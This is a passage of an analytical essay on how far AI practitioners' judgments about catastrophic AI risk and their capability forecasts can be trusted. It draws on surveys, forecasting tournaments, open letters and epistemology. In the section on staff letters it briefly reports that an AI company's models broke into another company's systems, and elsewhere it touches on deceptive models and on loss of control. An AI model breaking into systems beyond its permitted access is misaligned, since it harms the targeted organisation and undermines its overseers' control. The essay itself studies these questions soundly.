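Baum thought AI was a plausible candidate for such a campaign. Large corporations were developing the technology and had a strong financial incentive to avoid regulation, they could quote plenty of sincere skeptics, and nobody could settle the question by looking at past cases. But he found no skepticism about superintelligence that was as politicized as in those earlier disputes. The skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they mostly weren't attacking their opponents personally. He saw hints of politics among academics who played down hype to protect their field's funding, public intellectuals with a story of progress to defend, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg.

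Baum also drew on a survey of 45 projects aimed at general AI, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks. The people on these projects had chosen to pursue general AI, so they don't represent the profession. Still, if developers tended to deny the danger of their own product, we would expect more than two projects to have dismissed it.

He warned that a company could profess skepticism even if its researchers didn't. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. If AI companies did the same, their public reassurances would not be reliable evidence of what their researchers believe, and an outsider would have to ask the researchers themselves, preferably in anonymous surveys. In such surveys, researchers often give a substantial chance of catastrophe, so a publicity campaign of this kind, if there were one, would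 do little to explain why some of them don't.

### Warnings as advertising

Calo's article in Undark states the opposite suspicion in full. It responded to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hundreds of AI scientists and many technology executives signed the statement, and Calo asked why people who profit from AI would lead the warnings.

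Calo's first reason was that talking about a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company less than fixing biased systems, compensating displaced workers or using less energy. His second was that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a business that hears how powerful AI is will fear being left behind without it. Governments may react similarly and decide they can't let China develop powerful AI first. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement but also warned that his company would leave Europe if regulations there became too burdensome.

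The L.A. Times reports that some cynics think leading companies stress the dangers of AI to attract rules that make it harder for new competitors to emerge. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small one can't. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further than Calo and calls the political effects of stories about superintelligence "very intentional". Calo, who knows many of the signatories, thinks most of them are sincerely worried.

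Calo's version is more plausible because a sincere warning can still be profitable, and may even sell better than an insincere one. But if the signatories are sincere, the marketing hypothesis explains only why companies let them speak and why newspapers cover them, not why they are worried. Calo thinks the risk is low, but he argues for this separately, saying there is no obvious path from today's models to an AI that could escape our control.

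Insiders also say the companies believe their own claims about their products. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that the companies' scientists and engineers pursue general AI as "an entirely serious goal", while outsiders often treat talk of it as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

### What company staff said in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It states that AI progress could accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version lists 1,171 signatories, and more signed later.

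The letter suggests that an employer's interest in avoiding regulation doesn't reliably silence its staff, but the signatories weren't defying their employers. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter's aim. An engineer whose chief executive has signed takes little risk by adding her name, and may even feel pressure to sign. The letter also appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so many signatories were reacting to the same event.

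For these reasons, the 1,171 signatures represent far fewer independent judgments. They also don't express a shared opinion about catastrophe. The letter never mentions extinction, and it asks for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk.

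The signatories gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate to slow the race if we are to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would prefer a planned response to a panicked one. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could have signed for the same reason.

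Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is better evidence about the marketing hypothesis, because it cost him money. He gave up his equity by leaving, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had been at the company for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Most researchers who had left AI companies over such worries had stayed for years and cashed out first, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Coxon still has a financial interest in the industry, though, because he holds stock in OpenAI, his previous employer.

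His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. He also had little time to observe the company. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to.

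In posts quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements make them look more skeptical than they are, whereas a company that used fear as advertising would want them to sound more alarmed. This is one man's account of private conversations, but it is easy to check in principle by comparing what executives say in interviews with how they answer anonymously.

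Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and isn't clearly on course to find one. Telling customers and regulators this about the company's most important problem would be odd marketing. However, he also said that the risk from present models, which are the ones Anthropic sells, is low. And because he works on alignment, he has a professional interest in the problem being important, just as a product engineer has an interest in it being manageable.

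### Explaining both alarm and dismissal

A critic can say that an executive who calls AI safe wants to avoid regulation, and that one who says it could kill everyone wants to advertise it or keep out competitors. If financial interest can explain either statement equally well, knowing that an executive has such an interest doesn't help the critic predict which statement he will make.

Financial interest can still give a critic reason to trust a judge less, whichever view he expresses. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, that an independent judge will be skeptical with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.4 if it is high. Suppose also that there is an even chance that financial interest decides what the judge says, and that it then produces alarm or dismissal equally often. The degree to which a skeptic's statement favours low risk falls from 2 to 1 to 0.65/0.45,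 or about 1.4 to 1. The degree to which a worried judge's statement favours high risk falls from 3 to 1 to 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6 to 1. Both statements become weaker evidence, so a critic can't use this account to dismiss only the people she disagrees with.

A more useful account would specify who has an interest at stake and what that interest should lead them to say. A company that leads its competitors might gain from costly safety rules, while one that is trying to catch up would lose. An employee whose shares are about to vest has a reason to avoid saying anything that might lower their price. Researchers could test such predictions, for example by checking whether employees become more outspoken after selling their shares.

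Money alone cannot easily explain the difference Coxon described between his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand them well. Yet the two companies compete in the same market and pay people in much the same way. Hiring is a more natural explanation, since people who left OpenAI because they wanted more caution founded Anthropic and presumably attracted others who agreed with them.

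Money may influence what people conclude from the danger more than whether they see it. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff think they must build the technology despite the risk because nobody else will act responsibly. He also thinks the industry exaggerates its fear of OpenAI and China and uses it to justify moving faster. The belief that one's own company must win the race is convenient for anyone who works there, and a person can hold it whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 30. If alarmed staff are engaging in motivated reasoning, it is most likely to show up in this belief. Surveys that collect only probability estimates would miss it, as would surveys of current employees, which leave out people who stopped believing their company must win and resigned.

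## Whether practitioners' forecasts err in the same direction

Training, benchmarks, memories and money could each lead practitioners to make the same error, but evidence about those causes doesn't show that practitioners do err in the same direction. Testing that requires forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. Independent errors mostly cancel in a large group, so a median forecast far below the true value means that the group shared an error on that question. That error may only reflect an event nobody could have foreseen, but repeated misses in the same direction make a persistent bias more likely.

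Combining economists' forecasts cancels less of their error than it would if the forecasters were unbiased. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined the predictions that professional forecasters send to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The combined forecast had only a moderate advantage over individual forecasters, whereas simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time. The combined forecast also tended to be less accurate when the forecasters disagreed more. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing random scatter, not shared bias.

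### Dates that keep moving

AI Impacts also asks its survey respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, by 2042 in December 2024. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.) The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

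The change in forecasts between surveys does not show that the earlier respondents were too cautious. The kind of machine they were asked about does not exist yet, and if it arrives in 2060, the 2016 respondents will have been nearly right and the 2024 respondents badly wrong. People should also revise their forecasts when they learn something new. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a forecaster who changed her date after trying them did not necessarily reason badly before.

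A long series of revisions in one direction would be more suspicious. Someone who expects to lower her estimate next year should lower it now, so a good forecaster can't predict which way she will next revise it. But AI Impacts' series contains only three revisions, and the first was no larger than the change caused by cleaning the data.

The wording of the question also greatly affects forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision since 2022. Both figures were below the previous survey's 37 years, so wording can't explain the whole shift. But the shift was much smaller for concrete tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier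 and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

Practitioners weren't the only people to revise their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes similar shifts in prediction markets and models based on computing power, and treats the agreement between methods as a stronger signal. These methods are not very independent, since the people who use them all read the same news about AI. Still, if outsiders also moved their dates earlier, the revisions alone are no reason to blame the profession's culture.

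### Forecasts with known outcomes

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' first survey, noted that experts expected many of its milestones within a decade, which would then provide evidence of how reliable individual experts are. Some later forecasts already look too cautious. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would be years before AI could write a high school history essay or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Benchmark scores are cleaner tests of forecasts, because someone has to judge whether an essay is good enough.

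In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. Four of these concerned what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

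| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than the experts expected on all four questions. They had given one of these results a 43.5 per cent chance and another a 21 per cent chance, so neither is strong evidence of error by itself. The run of four looks worse. If the questions were unrelated, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four results would occur. But the questions are closely related, since the same advances in language models raised scores on all of them. If a single advance decided all four results, the chance could be as high as 8.6 per cent, the figure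 for the least likely one. The evidence for a consistent bias is therefore somewhere between strong and rather weak.

Seemingly minor rules can decide whether a forecast was too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) counted 69.6 per cent as the best result on MATH by the end of June 2023. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3 per cent with a tool for running code. Another commenter replied that the questions assumed no calculator, since a program can try a thousand possible answers until one fits. The commenter conceded, however, that the Metaculus question might not have said so. Allowing such tools would change a forecast of 80 per cent from too high to too low.

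Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts for the same test in 2021. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for June 2022, but the result was 50.3 per cent because one new model had raised the record from about 7 per cent. Jumps like this are a rival explanation to shared culture, since forecasters with nothing in common except the published evidence would all have predicted too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models became much better at once people prompted them to work step by step.

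Some forecasts became much more accurate after the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, published new forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, and both results fell well within the range he expected.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. No model had solved any of the hard problems when the benchmark launched. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

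The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That may be right, but GPT-5.2 achieved its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's organisers keep adding new problems, so a later set might be harder. The set also had only 15 problems, according to a reader of the Institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. Since the record goes to the best of many models, luck could easily have added a few points to the record score.

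### Outsiders on the same questions

In the 2022 tournament, people outside the profession forecast AI less accurately than the AI experts did. They should have done better if machine learning culture makes practitioners underestimate AI. Superforecasters gave all four AI results a lower probability than the experts did, averaging 9.7 per cent against the experts' 24.6 per cent. Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters for their forecasts on MATH and MMLU.

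One reason seems to be that the superforecasters knew less about the field. In the tournament's first stage, they thought it very unlikely that any model would exceed 55 per cent on the MATH benchmark by 2024. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the paper that had just reported a score of 50 per cent.

The public has tended to expect even less progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters and a sample of the public forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR, whose measurements determine the outcome, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was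 already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The order was similar for forecasts about ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that when panelists were asked when AI would overtake the superforecasters, the median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, while the public said 2033. In July 2026 the Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. When AI will overtake them remains an open question, since the announcement claims only parity. Dominus (2026) adds in *The copier line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, no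 forecaster has reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question.

Superforecasters sometimes expect more of AI than experts do and sometimes less, and the public usually expects the least. This is weak evidence for blaming machine learning culture. The panel's "experts" include economists and policy researchers, but computer scientists gave much the same forecasts as the other experts in the first three rounds.

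The comparison doesn't rule out excessive caution among practitioners. They know more than outsiders, so they ought to forecast better, and a culture of caution might have cancelled part of their advantage. If their knowledge alone would have led them to give the Olympiad result a 30 per cent chance, and caution reduced that to 8.6 per cent, they would still have beaten the superforecasters. Outsiders also learn about AI partly from practitioners. At least one participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's blog as a warning not to underestimate progress, and misplaced caution could spread the same way.

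The best evidence for a cultural cause is Steinhardt's impression in 2022 that experts, himself included, had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters he was paying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats this as though it also held for 2023, but Steinhardt wrote that year that the experts had done better than the generalists. He suspected that some of the difference was due to effort, because the experts' earlier "forecasts" were remarks in hallway conversations and their later ones were formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy. If he is right, practitioners' casual opinions may be more cautious than the forecasts they make when they work out a number. That would matter for surveys in which respondents answer quickly and are never scored for accuracy.

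One could test this with people who have similar technical knowledge but a different culture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group somewhat like that. Of 421 forecasters, 73 per cent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they predicted 62 per cent, and the result was 82.

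That is a good record, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and answering different questions from the tournament's. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Even people who were very bullish on AI sometimes underestimated it, which is another reason not to attribute every low forecast to a skeptical culture.

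### When practitioners expected too much

Practitioners have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, said in a talk that his eleven-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. The project's successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in late 2020, but people almost everywhere else still had to drive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training radiologists long after those five years.

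These examples are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often practitioners expect too much. Urmson was also describing a goal as much as making a forecast. Still, together with the founders' promises, the examples make it hard to believe that practitioners have a fixed habit of playing AI down.

Epoch AI's forecasters only partly fit the idea that practitioners may underestimate test scores but overestimate how soon AI will change ordinary life, where roads, patients and regulators can slow its adoption. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, predicting 2 per cent when the result was about 0.6. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting 16 billion dollars when it reached 30.4 billion. They also overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified,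 a test of fixing real software faults, predicting 88 per cent when it was 80.9.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50, so the experts were further off. The experts also expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and on that subject they were more accurate. If experts share a tendency, it looks more like enthusiasm for technology than skepticism about it.

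### Estimating ρ from a track record

To estimate ρ, the error correlation that limits how many independent judgments a crowd can be worth, one needs each person's error on each resolved question. The published summaries give only group figures, so the following numbers are invented. Two researchers forecast four benchmark scores, and each error is the forecast minus the result, in percentage points.

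| Question | First researcher's error | Second researcher's error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −10 | 200 |
| B | −10 | −20 | 200 |
| C | +10 | −10 | −100 |
| D | −20 | −20 | 400 |

The product is positive when both researchers err on the same side. Dividing the average product by the average squared error gives the estimate:

ρ ≈ 175 / 250 = 0.7

At that level, an unlimited number of such researchers would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

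A spreadsheet's correlation function would give a lower figure, 0.41, for the same errors because it first subtracts each person's average error. This removes the tendency we are looking for, that of both researchers to guess too low. The 0.41 measures only whether their errors rise and fall together from one question to the next.

Four questions are far too few to estimate either figure reliably. The estimate of ρ falls to 0.5 without question D and rises to 0.89 without question C. The next table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more questions, if a large group's errors suggest a ρ of 0.3. It assumes that the shared errors are normally distributed around zero and independent across questions.

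| Resolved questions | 95 per cent interval for ρ | Most independent judgments a crowd could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 to 0.78 | 1.3 to 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.17 to 0.57 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| 50 | 0.23 to 0.40 | 2.5 to 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.25 to 0.37 | 2.7 to 4.0 |

About 50 questions would give a usable estimate if they depended on different developments. If the shared errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, 50 questions would be about as informative as 34 unrelated ones, and at a correlation of 0.5, only about as informative as four. Researchers would therefore have to collect questions over many years and from several parts of AI, rather than use 50 benchmarks that all depend on the next generation of language models.

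AI Impacts' surveys may eventually supply much of the evidence on whether practitioners' forecasts err in the same direction. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, each with about 250 estimates, and respondents expected most of the tasks to become feasible within ten years. Checking these forecasts would require someone to determine when each task became feasible. That is hard because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could manage it within a year, even if none tries.

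The answer might also be out of date by then. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters can now privately consult the same AI system. This might make practitioners' errors more like each other's, and more like those of outsiders who use the same system, even if the profession's culture doesn't change.

### From capability to catastrophe

Even good evidence that practitioners underestimate AI's capabilities would not show that they underestimate catastrophic risk, which also depends on whether people keep control of capable systems and how they respond to early failures. A practitioner might underestimate both how well AI will score in mathematics next year and how well governments will respond to failures. The first mistake would lower her estimate of the risk, and the second would raise it.

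In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of people die within a five-year period, which leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

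Leaving aside the possibilities in between, an imaginary expert might accept both figures, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. If she raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent because she has underestimated AI before, her overall estimate rises from 3.6 per cent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) to 6.8. But her record, like the history of the AI winters, gives her no reason to change the 10 per cent figure, and she and a more worried colleague may disagree most about that figure. Panelists' written reasons suggest the same. They agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

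The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. These results don't support dismissing either the skeptics or the worried as worse forecasters. They also aren't strong evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the 38 questions ranged from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed very little.

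Questions about harm and human response would be a more direct test than benchmark scores. The median expert on the panel gives a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050, compared with 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. Experts and superforecasters give even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them.

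## When explaining a belief justifies discounting it

Nobody can score practitioners' judgments about catastrophe the way they can score practitioners' forecasts of benchmark results. Critics who want to discount those judgments therefore have to argue from how practitioners came to hold them. This kind of argument needs care because every belief, true or false, has a cause.

In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) starts with an explanation that supports a belief. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

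Other explanations give a cause for a belief but no reason to hold it. If someone tells an atheist, "You only believe that because your parents were atheists", the cause seems to have nothing to do with whether God exists. This is a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people hold a belief without depending on whether it is true. Cultural explanations can be of either kind, and both kinds might be true of the same researcher. "She doubts the risk because her professors did" sounds like the remark about the atheist's parents, while "She doubts it because she has watched AI systems fail for ten years" sounds more like the example of the baby's name, because the cause is also a reason.

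### The argument premise by premise

In the following argument, skepticism means the view that the risk is small, whether negligible or just too small to deserve attention now.

1. Practitioners would be skeptical whether or not the risk were large.
2. If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is poor evidence that it is true.
3. Therefore practitioners' skepticism is poor evidence that the risk is small.

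Premise 2 follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. If practitioners are as likely to be skeptical when the risk is large as when it is small, the ratio is 1, and their skepticism shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

A belief can be reasonable and still give other people no new evidence. Suppose a woman posts a letter in a town where 99 letters in 100 arrive the next day, and she believes that hers will. She would believe this even if hers were the one that went astray, but her belief is reasonable because the post is reliable. A neighbour who already knows how reliable the post is learns nothing from hearing what she expects. A practitioner who dismisses AI catastrophe because most prophecies of technological doom have failed is in much the same position. If the debunking argument is sound, we should stop counting her opinion as evidence and look at the record she relies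 on, but we shouldn't conclude that she is wrong or unreasonable.

Premise 1, which restates (P), is the doubtful one. It is most plausible for the years when AI systems could do very little. A laboratory in 2012 would have looked the same whether uncontrollable systems were going to appear in 2040 or never. Its programs would have mislabelled the same photographs, and practitioners could not have told from anything they saw at work which future they were in. But everyone else was in the same position, including the few people who were already worried. They too would have held their view either way.

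In 2012, the difference between good judges and bad ones could have been how well they assessed the arguments. We can therefore ask, as Barnett does about persuasion, how likely practitioners were to reject the case for catastrophe if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. If most of them had never heard the case, as Krueger recalls, the two probabilities were about equal and premise 1 was roughly true of them. Premise 1 is much harder to believe of practitioners today, because about half of those surveyed put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and Krueger reports that concern grew as AI improved.

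### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford and Harvard students of his generation mostly held opposite views about meaning, though both groups knew the same arguments. This made him worry about his own beliefs, because he would probably have held the opposite view if he had gone to Harvard.

According to a review of Cohen's book in New Left Review, he proposed that it is irrational to keep a belief from one's upbringing after realising that a different upbringing would have instilled a rival belief. He applied this to his childhood Marxism and his Oxford philosophy. The reviewer found the proposal strained, since few people will call their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. That objection doesn't apply to the Oxford example, in which each side had heard the other's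 case.

Cohen's principle is still too strong. A doctor might have believed in homeopathy if homeopaths had brought her up, but she needn't give up her belief in vaccines, because clinical trials support it and she can cite them without relying on her teachers' authority. Cohen had no comparable evidence for the Oxford view. Two equally able groups had reached opposite conclusions from the same arguments, and no outside test could show which was right. At most one could be right, so a student who knows only that she picked up her view from one of the two schools should be no more than about 50 per cent confident in it.

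Some philosophers deny that facts about upbringing ever give a reason to abandon a belief. They see the challenge as a form of general skepticism, the worry that we might be wrong about everything. Cohen's case seems to go beyond that, because he had specific evidence that the teaching at one of two good universities had led most of its students into error, and no independent reason to think it was the other university rather than his own.

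Machine learning fits this pattern only loosely. Practitioners have no equivalent of Cohen's Harvard, a second group with equal technical knowledge and a different education that reached the opposite view. AI safety researchers come closest, but many of them chose their field because they were already worried, whereas Cohen didn't choose Oxford for its position on meaning. Practitioners with similar backgrounds, such as LeCun and Bengio, also hold opposite views on the risk, so training can't explain much of the difference.

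### Climate scientists and structural engineers

Every science gives its members similar training. Climate scientists learn the same physics and use models that share components. Structural engineers learn the same formulas, follow the same codes, and often work for firms that profit from building. Yet people reasonably trust climate scientists about warming and engineers about bridges. A debunking argument based only on shared training would go much too far, because it would require us to discount nearly all expert agreement.

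Premise 1 is false for these professions. If engineers' formulas overstated the strength of steel, engineers would notice beams bending too far and some bridges falling, and they would change their shared training. Whether to discount a profession's shared belief therefore depends on whether the profession would have found out if it were wrong. At least three things make that more likely: frequent feedback on the question itself, independent lines of evidence, and rewards for showing that colleagues are mistaken.

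Experts can get feedback on their judgment about an event without observing the event itself. Climate scientists haven't observed the year 2100, but they can check some projections made decades ago against what has happened since. They can also test how their models respond to a known disturbance when a large volcanic eruption cools the planet for a year or two. Engineers design for earthquakes that a given city may not see for centuries, after testing structures on shaking platforms and inspecting damage from earthquakes elsewhere. It is fairer to ask that practitioners have feedback on the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe than to demand that they witness one before anyone trusts them about it.

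| Part of the question | Feedback practitioners get |
|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become? | Frequent, from benchmark results |
| Will they act against their makers' intentions? | Some, from tests and incidents involving current systems |
| Will safeguards work on far more capable systems? | Little, because those systems don't exist yet |
| Could people recover from a very large failure? | None so far |

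Practitioners have an advantage over outsiders in the first two rows. Their forecasts of capability have sometimes been much too low, but they find out within a year or two and can adjust. An engineer who reports that training made a current model less deceptive is describing something she measured. When she adds that similar training will work on a system able to outwit her, she is extrapolating, though from better knowledge than most people have. She has no special knowledge about the last row, because recovery would depend on governments, armies and power grids. Outsiders have no better record there, because nobody gets feedback on an AI catastrophe.

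Practitioners' views should therefore count as evidence without settling the whole question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) gives an example of this partial deference. He trusts his local weather forecaster's judgment, but she doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, he should instead adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding.

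A practitioner who has never met the case for catastrophic risk resembles this forecaster. Her present opinion matters less than the one she would hold after considering the arguments. Gates's interviews come closest to measuring that later opinion, and a modest majority of the researchers in them called the first argument they heard valid at some point. That response is more favorable than the near-unanimous dismissal outsiders used to report, but a researcher can call an argument valid and still think the danger small.

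Independent lines of evidence protect a profession from a mistake in any one of them. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores are prone to different errors, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Some skeptical practitioners cite the field's failed promises and others cite the lack of any demonstration of the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly and keep control of it. The argument about adoption would stand even if everyone had misread the AI winters. But the failed promises are mainly evidence about timing, and the lack of a demonstration is not evidence where no test exists. Skeptics therefore have fewer independent arguments about the danger itself than a list of their arguments would suggest. People who worry about catastrophe have a similar problem, because their best experiments concern present models and their arguments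 about future ones share many assumptions.

The machine learning field richly rewards people who show on a benchmark that their colleagues are wrong. The researchers behind AlexNet overturned the field's low opinion of neural networks that way. There has been no comparable reward for showing that colleagues are wrong about extinction, and those who raised the subject at a conference in 2023 felt marginalised. This is partly because feedback is poor, and a profession can't easily reward correct dissenters until it can tell who was correct. The field can still give prestige to people who find flaws in a safety test or break a safeguard, which would improve judgments about the middle rows of the table.

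A profession can also be excellent at most of its work and wrong about a question it has stopped testing. AI researchers dismissed multilayer neural networks because of a proof about single-layer ones, even though they were getting feedback on their other methods at the time. So an outsider needs to know whether an error on this particular question would have been discovered, which practitioners' general reliability doesn't establish.

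### Dismissing opponents without assuming they are wrong

Someone already convinced that the risk is large may discount practitioners' skepticism by a shorter argument. She reasons that practitioners are wrong, and that since they are neither stupid nor ignorant of AI, something in their culture must have blinded them. The philosopher David Christensen explains what is wrong with this reasoning in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*.

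Christensen imagines splitting a restaurant bill with a friend. Both do the sum in their heads, and over the years each has been right equally often. He gets $43 and she gets $45. He can't reasonably dismiss her answer as a mistake just because it differs from his. Christensen's principle, which he calls Independence, is that one should decide how much weight to give someone's opinion in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". Without a rule like this, a person with no expertise could dismiss any number of experts just because they disagree with her.

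A critic who treats every additional skeptic as further proof of how strong the culture is makes a mistake like one Elga describes. In his example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she was right, the disagreement would itself be evidence that she was the better judge. She could then establish her superiority by disagreeing often and blaming her friend for most of the mistakes.

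A quick way to discount a belief is to assume it is false and infer that the people who hold it are biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this the "Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy". Yampolskiy's definition of skeptics as people at odds with a scientific consensus encourages it. Russell's suspicion of tribalism is a harder case. Someone with no view about the risk can see that "calculators didn't take over" is a poor argument, but Russell also had to assume that his colleagues had no better arguments, and a skeptic would dispute that.

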